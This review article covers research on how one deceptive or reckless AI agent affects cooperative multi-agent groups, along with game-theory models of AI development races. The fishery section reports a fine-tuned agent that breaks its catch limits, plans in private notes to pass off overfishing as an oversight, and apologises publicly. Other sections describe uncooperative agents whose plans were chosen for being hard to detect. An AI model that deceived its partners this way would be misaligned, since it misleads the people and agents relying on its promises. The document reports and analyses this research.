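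The mixed games all used the same prompt, and each model's agents sat in neighbouring seats, so the results may reflect seat position as well as model. Gemini groups with one Qwen seat succeeded in 37 percent of only 30 games, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 53 percent. The evidence for the last-round explanation is stronger. Of the 385 mixed games that failed, 323 included a Qwen agent. The researchers calculated that 298 of those would have succeeded if every Qwen agent that skipped the last payment had paid 2 and no other agent had acted differently.

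### A fishery that one agent exhausted

A missed payment in the last round does immediate harm, but early overfishing also leaves fewer fish for later. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had five agents share a lake that started with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose how much to catch, then saw one another's catches and discussed them. The remaining fish doubled before the next month, up to 100 tons, so the five could take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, indefinitely. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own long-term income.

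The researchers made the newcomers by further training copies of the model Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads. In one set of documents, people mostly use AI assistants to exploit others, and in another they mostly use them to help others. Neither set covers how an agent should behave in a fishery. The other four agents ran on Qwen3-32B without this training.

| Group | Lasted 12 months | Average survival |
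|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Four ordinary agents and one "prosocial" agent | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four ordinary agents and one "antisocial" agent | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |

In the first month, the antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons, while each of the other four caught 10. That left 36.7 tons, which would grow back to 73.4. The lake could then sustain a total catch of only 36.7 tons, so the other agents' usual 40 tons would have been too much even if the antisocial agent had stopped fishing. All five together could have taken no more than 23.4 tons if the lake was to be restored within a month.

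The others could see the overfishing and complain about it, but the paper describes no way for them to fine or exclude anyone. In one run, the newcomer caught 30 tons, then agreed to a limit of 10. In its private notes, it proposed catching 12 because the excess would look like an oversight. It planned 12 tons for each of the next two months, apologised in public each time, and in the fourth month took half of the last 30 tons. The lake couldn't have held 30 tons by then if the other four had each kept catching 10, so they must have cut back, which left more fish for the newcomer to take.

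This strategy didn't help the newcomer's income either. If it caught what it planned, it ended that run with 69 tons, compared with 120 for an agent that catches 10 tons a month for a year. Across all the runs, the newcomer caught more than it had last promised in 82 percent of the months that followed a promise.

Kumar and colleagues also tested groups made up entirely of one kind of newcomer, and these results don't predict how a single newcomer affects a group. A single prosocial agent was almost harmless, but groups of five prosocial agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs. A third kind of newcomer, trained on text about misbehaving AI systems, exhausted the lake in all 15 runs when it made up the whole group, but 5 of 15 groups survived when it replaced only one member.

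The antisocial agent had a similar effect when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. But ordinary OLMo groups exhausted the lake half the time, so replacing one of their members is a weaker test.

### Newcomers designed to be uncooperative

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, had the same difficulty with several models. They used the same family of simulations with four agents and instructed one of them to be uncooperative. It followed one of six strategies, such as open greed, deception, threats or panic buying. Another model drafted several plans for this agent, chose one partly by how persuasive and hard to detect it was, and revised it after each round.

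| Model | Groups lasting 12 rounds, all cooperative | Groups lasting 12 rounds, one uncooperative agent | Average survival in rounds, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 to 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 to 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 to 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 to 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 to 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 to 1.0 |

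Only the two GPT models formed perfectly stable cooperative groups, although the paper's abstract describes cooperative groups in general that way. Groups of the last three models mostly collapsed even without an uncooperative agent, so their failures after one replaced a member show little about its influence.

The GPT-4.1-mini groups had some spare capacity. In the cooperative runs, each of the four agents collected 120 units over 12 rounds, or 10 per round. If the lake followed the rules described above, it could sustain a catch of 50 tons a month, and the group took only 40. A newcomer could then have caught 20 tons a month, twice the usual amount, indefinitely without depleting the stock. One of the plans called for 25. If the other three agents kept catching 10 each, the stock at the start of each month would fall from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and the lake would run out in the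 fourth month.

The survival rates with an uncooperative agent are averages over the six strategies, whose effects differed a great deal. In the fishery with GPT-4.1-mini, groups collapsed fastest with agents that were openly greedy or rushed to take fish first. They lasted longest with an agent that overfished only to punish others for exceeding a limit. Since the planning system selected for effective strategies, these results apply better to a determined saboteur than to a careless model from another lab.

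### A defector that began to contribute

Unlike in the fishery, four Claude agents in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) held a habitual defector at 99.5 percent cooperation. The five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, and each had 20 tokens per round. Contributions grew by 60 percent before the equal split, so an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed.

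The defector was Qwen Plus, a different model from the two Qwen models above. It never contributed anything when it played with copies of itself and could not communicate. In the group with four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents could exchange public and private messages, and there was no manager.

The researchers count an agent as cooperating in a round if it contributes anything, and they average across all five agents. Two runs of 20 rounds contain 200 such decisions, so a cooperation rate of 99.5 percent means that exactly one contribution was zero. If Qwen had never contributed, the rate could not have exceeded 80 percent. The average contribution was 19.5 tokens out of 20, so even if Qwen accounted for all the missing tokens, it gave about 17.5 per round on average. Qwen had largely stopped defecting, so the Claude agents were not tolerating a defector.

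Even without the four Claude agents, Qwen's cooperation rose from zero to 62 percent when it could exchange messages with its own copies, with an average contribution of 5.7 tokens. The fair comparison for the mixed group is therefore 62 percent rather than zero.

In other groups, the agents elected one of themselves as manager every five rounds. The manager could see each agent's contribution, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. Seyedin and colleagues tested groups that contained five of their six models, first with a manager and then without.

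| Model left out of the group | Cooperation with an elected manager | Cooperation without a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 100% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99% | 86.5% |
| Grok 3 | 99% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 80.5% |

Cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen and barely changed in the one that didn't. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that, without a manager, peers can contain one defector but not two, in this case Qwen and Grok. This is hard to reconcile with the group without Grok, where Qwen was the only habitual defector and cooperation still fell to 85.5 percent. Which models fill the other four places may matter as much as the number of defectors.

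These differences are also uncertain because each group without a manager had only two runs, and repeating the same baseline test sometimes gave very different results. Without messages or a manager, Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one set of runs and 55.5 percent in another, a larger gap than any in the table.

### A partner that sends false messages

Communication can also make a replacement more damaging. In the four-player stag hunt that El Mir and colleagues studied, each agent broadcast one word before acting. The disruptive agent was a script that always broadcast "stag" and then went after hares, which ruined every hunt. The researchers ran 20 trials of five rounds for each condition, 720 trials in total.

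In the first round, the other three agents hunted the stag 98 percent of the time. After seeing what the script had done, they hunted it 43 percent of the time in the second round and 38 percent in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 kept trying. The models that gave up earned an average of 2.42 per round, and those that persisted earned 0.45.

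When the scripted deceiver hunted hares only half the time, the group could have succeeded in about 50 percent of rounds if the other three agents had always hunted the stag. It succeeded in only 12 percent because those three no longer trusted the group to cooperate. They earned an average of 2.37 per round, less than the 3 they could have earned by always hunting hares.

### Do margin, visibility and enforcement explain the difference?

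A plausible explanation is that groups survive a bad member if they have resources to spare, can see who is responsible and can punish that member. The table compares groups from four of the experiments on these points.

| Group | Spare margin | Others could see each agent's actions | Penalties available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Gemini, one Qwen | None | Yes | No | 11 of 30 reached the target |
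| Five Claude Haiku, one Qwen | About 5 units | Yes | No | 30 of 30 reached the target |
| Four ordinary fishers, one antisocial | None | Yes | None described | 0 of 15 lasted the year |
| Three stag hunters, one deceiver | None | Yes | No | No successful hunts |
| Four Claude Sonnet, one Qwen | No target to miss | Totals only | No | 99.5% cooperation |

Spare margin is the best-supported explanation. The Gemini and Claude Haiku groups played the same game with the same prompt and newcomer, but the two models may differ in ways other than how much they pay. A cleaner test would keep the five Gemini agents and lower the target from 120 to 118. If spare margin is the explanation, almost all of those groups should succeed.

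The public goods game doesn't test margin because its payoffs have no threshold. If Qwen had given nothing while four Claude agents gave everything, each Claude agent would have received 25.6 tokens per round instead of 32, still more than the 20 it would have had if nobody contributed. A similar defection in the stag hunt leaves the cooperators with nothing. The contrast between the games is also larger when the stag hunt is measured by successful hunts rather than by cooperation. In the first round with a deceiver, about 74 percent of all agents in the stag hunt cooperated, but every hunt failed.

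Whether agents could see one another's actions doesn't explain the results in the table. They could in all three experiments where groups failed, while the Claude Sonnet agents saw only totals and messages. Information helps only if it arrives in time and the others can use it to improve the outcome. The last-round shortfall came too late for a response, and in the stag hunt no response could make up for the missing hunter. The fishers learned of the problem in the first month, but fishing less left more fish for the agent that caused it.

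None of these replacements changed only which messages agents could see. El Mir and colleagues varied this in groups without a deceiver. Agents that were told they could see only their neighbours' messages succeeded in 5 percent of rounds, while agents that had the same restriction but weren't told about it succeeded in every round. But the prompt for the informed agents also asked whether it was safe to cooperate, and the prompt for the uninformed agents omitted the number of players. Even when all messages were visible, the two wordings produced success rates of 70 and 100 percent, so the wording probably explains part of the difference.

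Enforcement can't explain why four Claude agents and one Qwen cooperated, since that group had no manager. The five mixed groups that got worse without a manager are better evidence that enforcement helps, because their members stayed the same. Seyedin and colleagues also report that a manager raised cooperation among Grok agents from 16 to 100 percent, but the groups with a manager could communicate and the baseline groups couldn't. Messages alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95 percent. Qwen's cooperation was 62 percent with messages alone and 56 to 76 percent with messages and a manager, so adding a manager had no clear effect.

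In another test, Seyedin and colleagues put a permanent manager from one model in charge of four workers from another. Cooperation was above 90 percent in all six pairings, and no manager spent anything on punishments or rewards. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the agents may have cooperated because they could talk.

The experiments also differ in whether the newcomer could be influenced. The deceiver in the stag hunt was a script that ignored everything the others did. The uncooperative agents in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' simulations received revised instructions every round to keep them uncooperative. The antisocial fisher listened to objections and planned its next excuse. Qwen Plus, by contrast, became more cooperative whenever it could exchange messages, even with copies of itself. To separate the effect of the newcomer's openness to influence from the effect of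 the game, researchers would need to put the same newcomer into both the fishery and the public goods game, with the same four partners each time.

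## Why the most reckless competitor can set the safety level in a race

The agents in the seat-replacement experiments never competed for a prize that only one of them could win. Such a prize gives careful agents a reason to match the most reckless one, even if they would all prefer everyone to be careful.

Suppose several AI agents collect data from one website, and the agent that sends requests fastest is the most likely to win a contract. The site blocks all automated traffic if any agent's request rate passes a limit that none of them knows. A slower agent can match the fastest one's rate without making a block more likely.

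*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses races with this structure. Its main application is AI development, but it also mentions criminal gangs that fight over a city and risk a crackdown on all of them if the violence goes too far.

Each of N players chooses a level of recklessness xᵢ between 0 and a fixed maximum. Disaster strikes everyone with probability F(x_max), where x_max is the highest level any player chose and F rises with it. If there is no disaster, one player wins, and player i's chance of being that player is

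pᵢ = xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α measures how much an advantage in recklessness raises a player's chance of winning. A player 10 percent more reckless than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time if α is 3, and 95 percent if α is 30.

A player gets −1 in a disaster, 0 if it survives but loses, and πᵢ if it wins. A player with πᵢ = 0.1 values winning at a tenth of the loss from disaster, so it would accept at most one extra percentage point of disaster risk for ten points of winning. Its average payoff is

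Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] × pᵢ × πᵢ − F(x_max).

Suppose one player chooses level 80 and its rival chooses 100. If the first player moves up to 100, the highest level is still 100, so the risk of disaster doesn't change. With α = 3, its chance of winning rises from 34 to 50 percent. Any player below the maximum can gain this way, however little it values winning. So in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each player settles on a single level instead of choosing at random, all players choose the same level.

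Nobody gains by dropping below a common level of risk, because the others keep the risk where it is. The level lasts if nobody gains by going above it either. A player that goes above it raises its chance of surviving and winning by G and the risk of disaster by R. Since all players start from the same level, G and R are the same whichever player moves. The move is worthwhile if πᵢ × G is greater than R, so the player with the highest πᵢ is the first to find it worthwhile. If that player stays put, everyone else does too, so the other players' preferences don't affect which levels can last.

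### What one eager competitor costs the group

Polborn works through a case in which the risk of disaster rises in proportion to the highest level. Suppose everyone is at a level where this risk is r, and the player that values winning most, with value π, raises its level by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The risk of disaster rises by r percentage points, and a disaster costs the player 1 plus its expected prize of π/N. The gain and the loss balance when

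(1 − r) × απ(N − 1)/N² = r × (1 + π/N).

This gives the odds of disaster in the safest equilibrium:

r/(1 − r) = απ(N − 1) / [N(N + π)].

With five players, α = 3, and π = 0.1 for every player, r is about 4.5 percent. Raising one player's π to 0.5 increases r to about 18 percent.

The formula only rules out gains from small increases. When all five players are at 4.5 percent, a player could still gain slightly by raising its level by 30 percent. If the players consider increases of every size, the safest equilibria are at about 4.7 and 18.1 percent.

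The four careful players would still have been content with 4.7 percent. But if one of them stayed at that level while the others moved up to 18.1 percent, its chance of winning would fall from 20 percent to 0.4 percent, and it would face the same risk of disaster as everyone else.

The eager player loses too. Its average payoff is −0.099 at the higher level, but would have been 0.048 if all five had stayed at the lower one. It can't credibly promise to stay at the lower level, because it would gain by moving up while the others stayed low.

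Risk-seeking has the same effect as placing a high value on winning. Suppose a player finishes 0 tasks if there is a disaster, 10 if it loses and 11 if it wins. If it cares only about the average number of finished tasks, its π is (11 − 10)/(10 − 0) = 0.1. A risk-seeking agent with utility u(x) = x² values these outcomes at 0, 100 and 121, so its π is (121 − 100)/(100 − 0) = 0.21. One such agent among five would raise the risk in the safest equilibrium to about 9 percent.

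A more decisive contest (higher α) is also more dangerous. With two players at π = 0.1, the risk is 6.7 percent if α is 3 and about 42 percent if α is 30. If α is large enough, the only equilibrium is for every player to be maximally reckless, even if they all value winning very little compared with avoiding disaster.

The risk in this model is highest with two players if the highest π stays the same and is no greater than 1. At π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 4.7 percent with five. A single developer would have no rival to beat and so no reason to accept any risk. Raising one's level by 1 percent adds 0.75 percentage points to the chance of winning against one rival but only 0.48 against four, while a disaster is about equally bad in both cases.

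A larger group is also more likely to include someone who badly wants to win. Going from two players at π = 0.1 to five players that include one at π = 0.5 raises the risk from 6.7 to 18.1 percent. The mix of players can therefore matter more than the number of players.

### Why the safest equilibrium may not last

It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be maximally reckless. If all the others are, a player that holds back gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the linear example, any level of recklessness between the safest equilibrium and the maximum is also an equilibrium if all players choose it.

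Polborn notes that Hirshleifer expected players in weakest-link games to settle on the best equilibrium, and that only the safest one survives if players choose in turn. In experiments on the minimum-effort game, however, large groups of people drifted towards the worst equilibrium. A similar drift could happen here. If one of five players moves to a level with a 10 percent risk by mistake and the others match it, none of them can gain by going back to 4.7 percent alone.

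The model also assumes that players pay nothing directly for the level they choose. If a higher level requires more spending, for example on computing power, a player that values winning much less than the others may prefer to stay below them. This saves the player money, but the risk of disaster still depends on the highest level. High enough costs can also stop the leaders from choosing the maximum level when α is large.

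Another assumption is that all the players' systems share one unknown danger point. Polborn's example is the fear among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That danger depended on the laws of physics and not on who built the bomb. If each system could fail for its own reasons, one player's restraint would remove part of the total risk.

### When only the winner's safety matters

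*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

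Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is dse/μ. The cut makes disaster more likely only if the team wins, so the expected loss is d/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose full safety.

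More teams therefore reduce safety, the opposite of Polborn's result. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own corner-cutting. In Polborn's model, a player that goes above the others raises its own risk whether or not it would have won.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1. Setting e = 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

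| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but its closest rival determines how safe it can be. Suppose the leader has safety s and a capability lead of Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

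Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability varies widely. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. In this case, only low-capability teams skimp on safety, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information tends to make races more dangerous. But if enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, two teams that know both capabilities have a 42 percent chance of disaster, compared with 56 percent if each knows only its own. In the draft paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace much of the danger from public information to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. They find that when chance also affects who wins a two-team race, public information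 is often safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, although teams that learn they are close still cut corners.

Emery and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the total risk. The more it does, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take more risks, and partly because each team has a reason to rely on the other's precautions.

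### Does adding competitors make a race safer?

Some newer models, including one that Polborn co-wrote, contradict Polborn's result on the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

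Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a fixed total danger among the labs. As the number of labs grows, each lab's restraint removes less of the danger, and each lab can take the prize from more rivals by moving faster. The modeled chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

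If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, up to five. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. In Polborn's model, restraint by one lab achieves nothing if at least one rival stays at the old level.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about numbers without assuming that players work out an equilibrium. In its evolutionary model, players tend to imitate those that earn more. Pairs of players race for a prize, and unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones. An unsafe player loses everything with probability p, but this doesn't harm anyone else.

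The table gives average payoffs per round when s = 1.5 and the prize is much larger than anything players earn along the way. Payoffs are scaled so that each of two safe players gets 1.

| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe player | 3 × (1 − p) | 1.5 × (1 − p) |

Two unsafe players do better than two safe ones if 1.5 × (1 − p) is above 1, or p is below 33 percent. In that range, speed is worth the risk. When half the population plays safe and half plays unsafe, the unsafe players earn more if 4.5 × (1 − p) is above 1, or p is below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, imitation therefore favours unsafe play even though everyone would be better off if all played safe.

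This range widens as more teams join each race. A lone unsafe team takes the whole prize instead of sharing it, so in a race of N teams it gets N × 1.5 × (1 − p), where each team would get 1 if all were safe. If p is 78 percent, that is 0.66 in a race of two and 1.65 in a race of five. Han and colleagues add that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. In long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, safe strategies usually prevail.

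### A race game for people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned this kind of race into a game for pairs of people. In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues) ran the same game with language models.

Each player runs a company and chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moves the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The two companies also split 4 units per round in proportion to their speed, and a company that plays Safe loses 1 unit. Each company therefore nets 1 unit if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company nets 2.4 and the Safe one nets 0.6.

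The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied companies split the prize. A winner or tied winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out its prize and earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

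The table gives a company's average payoff in a nine-round race.

| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival that is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that never makes one, and it adds little risk. The rival ends up with 8.6. As in Polborn's model with a large α, the best reply to a cautious rival is to be slightly less cautious. But here the setback affects only the company that took the risk, so a reckless company harms its rival only by taking the prize.

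Acting unsafely is less attractive when a rival responds in kind, so Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy. At 60 percent, the most common strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy, and at 90 percent it is to start Safe and then copy.

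People did not follow this pattern closely. They played Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and their risk preferences, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played. They were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so, and they also tended to play it more when they fell behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these last two results in exploratory analyses, which can't establish that the rival's move caused the response.

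### Seven models, each racing against itself

Pham and colleagues tested seven models in two-player races, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent, and people averaged 56 percent.

The next table shows how often five of the models played Unsafe over whole races at each maximum risk, along with the evolutionary model's prediction.

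| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but much less so than the evolutionary model predicts. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk.

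Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk level and in almost none at the highest. It played Unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, so it probably also played Safe when the risk was 60 percent. If so, its copies chose the action that was better for both companies at every risk level. The evolutionary model predicts almost universal Unsafe play at 60 percent risk because its players imitate whoever earns more, without considering what is best for the pair.

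GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but seems to have followed different rules. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each population's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. An AI system that ignores its rival's recklessness would not become more reckless to match it.

The figure was 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 43 percent for Claude Opus 5. But two copies of a model often act alike because they see the same risk level, so one copy's last move can predict the other's next move without influencing it. Pham and colleagues conclude that this explains the Opus 5 result.

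Instructions also strongly affected how the models played. The researchers gave seven models, five of them from the main comparison, personas with six attitudes to risk. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company could therefore turn a careful model into the most reckless competitor by adding a sentence to its prompt.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger races. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results don't settle the theoretical dispute about the number of competitors, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding companies also changed the payoffs per round and lengthened the prompt.

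### Can a model that knows the rules work out the risk?

A model could play recklessly because it miscalculates rather than because it accepts the risk. To check for this, Pham and colleagues collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not among the seven.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
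| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could state the rules but usually couldn't work out what they implied for a choice between Safe and Unsafe. Showing it a verified calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52 to 76 percent. In a separate test, Qwen was given the immediate consequences of each move before it chose. It played Unsafe 61 percent of the time with this help and 52 percent without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

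The model's play also depended on how the actions were labeled. The researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe.

These results are a good reason not to infer Qwen's attitude to risk from its moves. They provide little evidence about the larger models, which didn't take the test. Claude Opus 5's moves changed sharply between risk levels, as they would if it had compared the payoffs correctly, but a simple rule such as "play Safe when the stated risk is high" would produce the same moves.

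Every race was self-play, so no careful model faced a reckless one. If a copy of Opus 5 that always plays Safe met a copy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that plays Unsafe 80 percent of the time, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, Gemini would average about 62 and Opus about 6. Two such copies of Opus would get 59 each. Against Gemini, Opus might start playing Unsafe too, as people tended to do. We can't tell from its races against itself, because at that risk level it seems to have met almost no Unsafe moves.

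## How the other agents respond to an aggressive one

One aggressive agent can make the others more or less aggressive, depending on the game. In a race for a single prize, a careful competitor gains by matching the most reckless one, but in the game of chicken, an agent does best to yield to an opponent that is certain to keep going.

Economists call an action a strategic complement if more of it by one agent gives the others a reason to do more of it, and a strategic substitute if it gives them a reason to do less. Suppose several assistants share a service that gives priority to whoever sends the most requests. If one assistant sends more, the others have a reason to send more too, so requests are complements. If the service slows down for everyone as traffic grows, each extra request is worth less and the others have a reason to send fewer, so requests are substitutes.

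"Complement" and "substitute" describe how agents react, and either reaction can be good or bad for the group. In the stag hunt, going after the stag is a complement, and a bold agent can draw its partner into a better outcome. Generosity can be a substitute, as when GPT-5.6 Luna agents paid less into a shared fund after a generous Grok agent joined.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied populations whose members differ in how well they form expectations. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they asked whether sophisticated or naive agents affect the result more. When agents' actions are strategic complements, naive agents have a disproportionate influence because sophisticated agents gain by partly imitating them. When actions are strategic substitutes, sophisticated agents gain by doing the opposite, which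 offsets what the naive agents do.

### One agent that never adjusts

The same reasoning applies to an aggressive agent that ignores everyone else. *Responders versus Non-responders* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1991) gives a general framework for populations in which some agents react and others don't.

Suppose one of six agents raises its action by 1 and stays there. Each of the other five changes its own action by b times the average change among the five agents other than itself. If b is 0.9, each responder first sees an average change of 0.2, because one of its five neighbours has moved by 1, and it raises its own action by 0.18. The average change it sees is now (1 + 4 × 0.18)/5 = 0.344, so its increase grows to 0.31. The process settles when each responder's change y satisfies

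y = b(1 + 4y)/5, which gives y = b/(5 − 4b).

In the last row of the table, one of the five responders instead stays at its original level whatever the others do.

| | b = 0.9 (complements) | b = 0 (no reaction) | b = −0.9 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each responder's action | +0.64 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Change in the group's total | +4.2 | +1 | +0.48 |
| Change in the total if one responder never moves | +2.6 | +1 | +0.53 |

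With complements, the other agents follow the aggressive one, turning an increase of 1 into an increase of 4.2. With substitutes, they cut back and cancel about half of the increase. An agent that doesn't respond is valuable with complements, because it adds nothing itself and gives the others less to follow. With substitutes, it makes the total slightly worse, because it doesn't cut back to offset the aggressive agent.

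In a group of 100 agents with b = 0.9, the total rises by about 9.3, but each responder moves by only 0.08. In a larger group, the aggressive agent has more influence over the total but less over any one responder.

### A price experiment with people

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, compared the two kinds of response. They put 76 students in groups of four, and each student chose a price from 1 to 30 in every period. A student's earnings depended on their own price and the average of the other three. The best reply to higher prices was a higher price in one version of the game and a lower price in the other. The two versions had the same equilibrium, and a given mistake reduced earnings by the same amount in both.

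After 15 periods, Fehr and Tyran announced a change that cut the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. With substitutes, the average price in the next period was 1.2 below the new equilibrium, and they found no statistically significant difference from equilibrium in any later period. With complements, the average price in the next period was 6.6 above the new equilibrium, and prices stayed measurably off for eight periods.

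In both versions, people chose prices close to the best reply to what they expected from the others. But their expectations were too high by an average of 8.0 with complements and 0.9 with substitutes. Someone who understood the change perfectly could still keep a high price because they thought the others would.

Only 26 percent of participants formed rational expectations with complements, compared with 49 percent with substitutes. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people notice a mistake more easily when the best reply to a slow player is very different from what that player does. Complements may therefore increase the number of agents that go wrong as well as amplify their effect.

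The experiment did not assign anyone to act aggressively, and its equilibrium was also the best outcome for everyone. Fehr and Tyran chose this design after pilot sessions with a different game, in which people tried to keep prices high together. Many people cooperate only if others do, so cooperation by some makes others more willing to cooperate, even when it doesn't increase what they would earn by cooperating.

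In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates only as long as its partner does will respond to aggression with aggression. This protects it from exploitation, but in a large group it also lets one aggressive agent provoke aggression in many others.

### Committing to press

When aggression is a substitute, an agent can gain by committing to it. In the game of chicken described earlier, if the partner thinks the agent will press with probability q, the partner earns 3(1 − q) + q on average by yielding and 4(1 − q) by pressing, so it should yield when q is above 50 percent.

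A risk-seeking partner is harder to intimidate. With the utility function u(x) = x², it yields only when q, the probability that the other agent presses, is above 87.5 percent. Two such agents that are unsure of each other also collide more often. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each presses 87.5 percent of the time and they collide in 77 percent of games, compared with 25 percent for two agents that care only about their average payoff.

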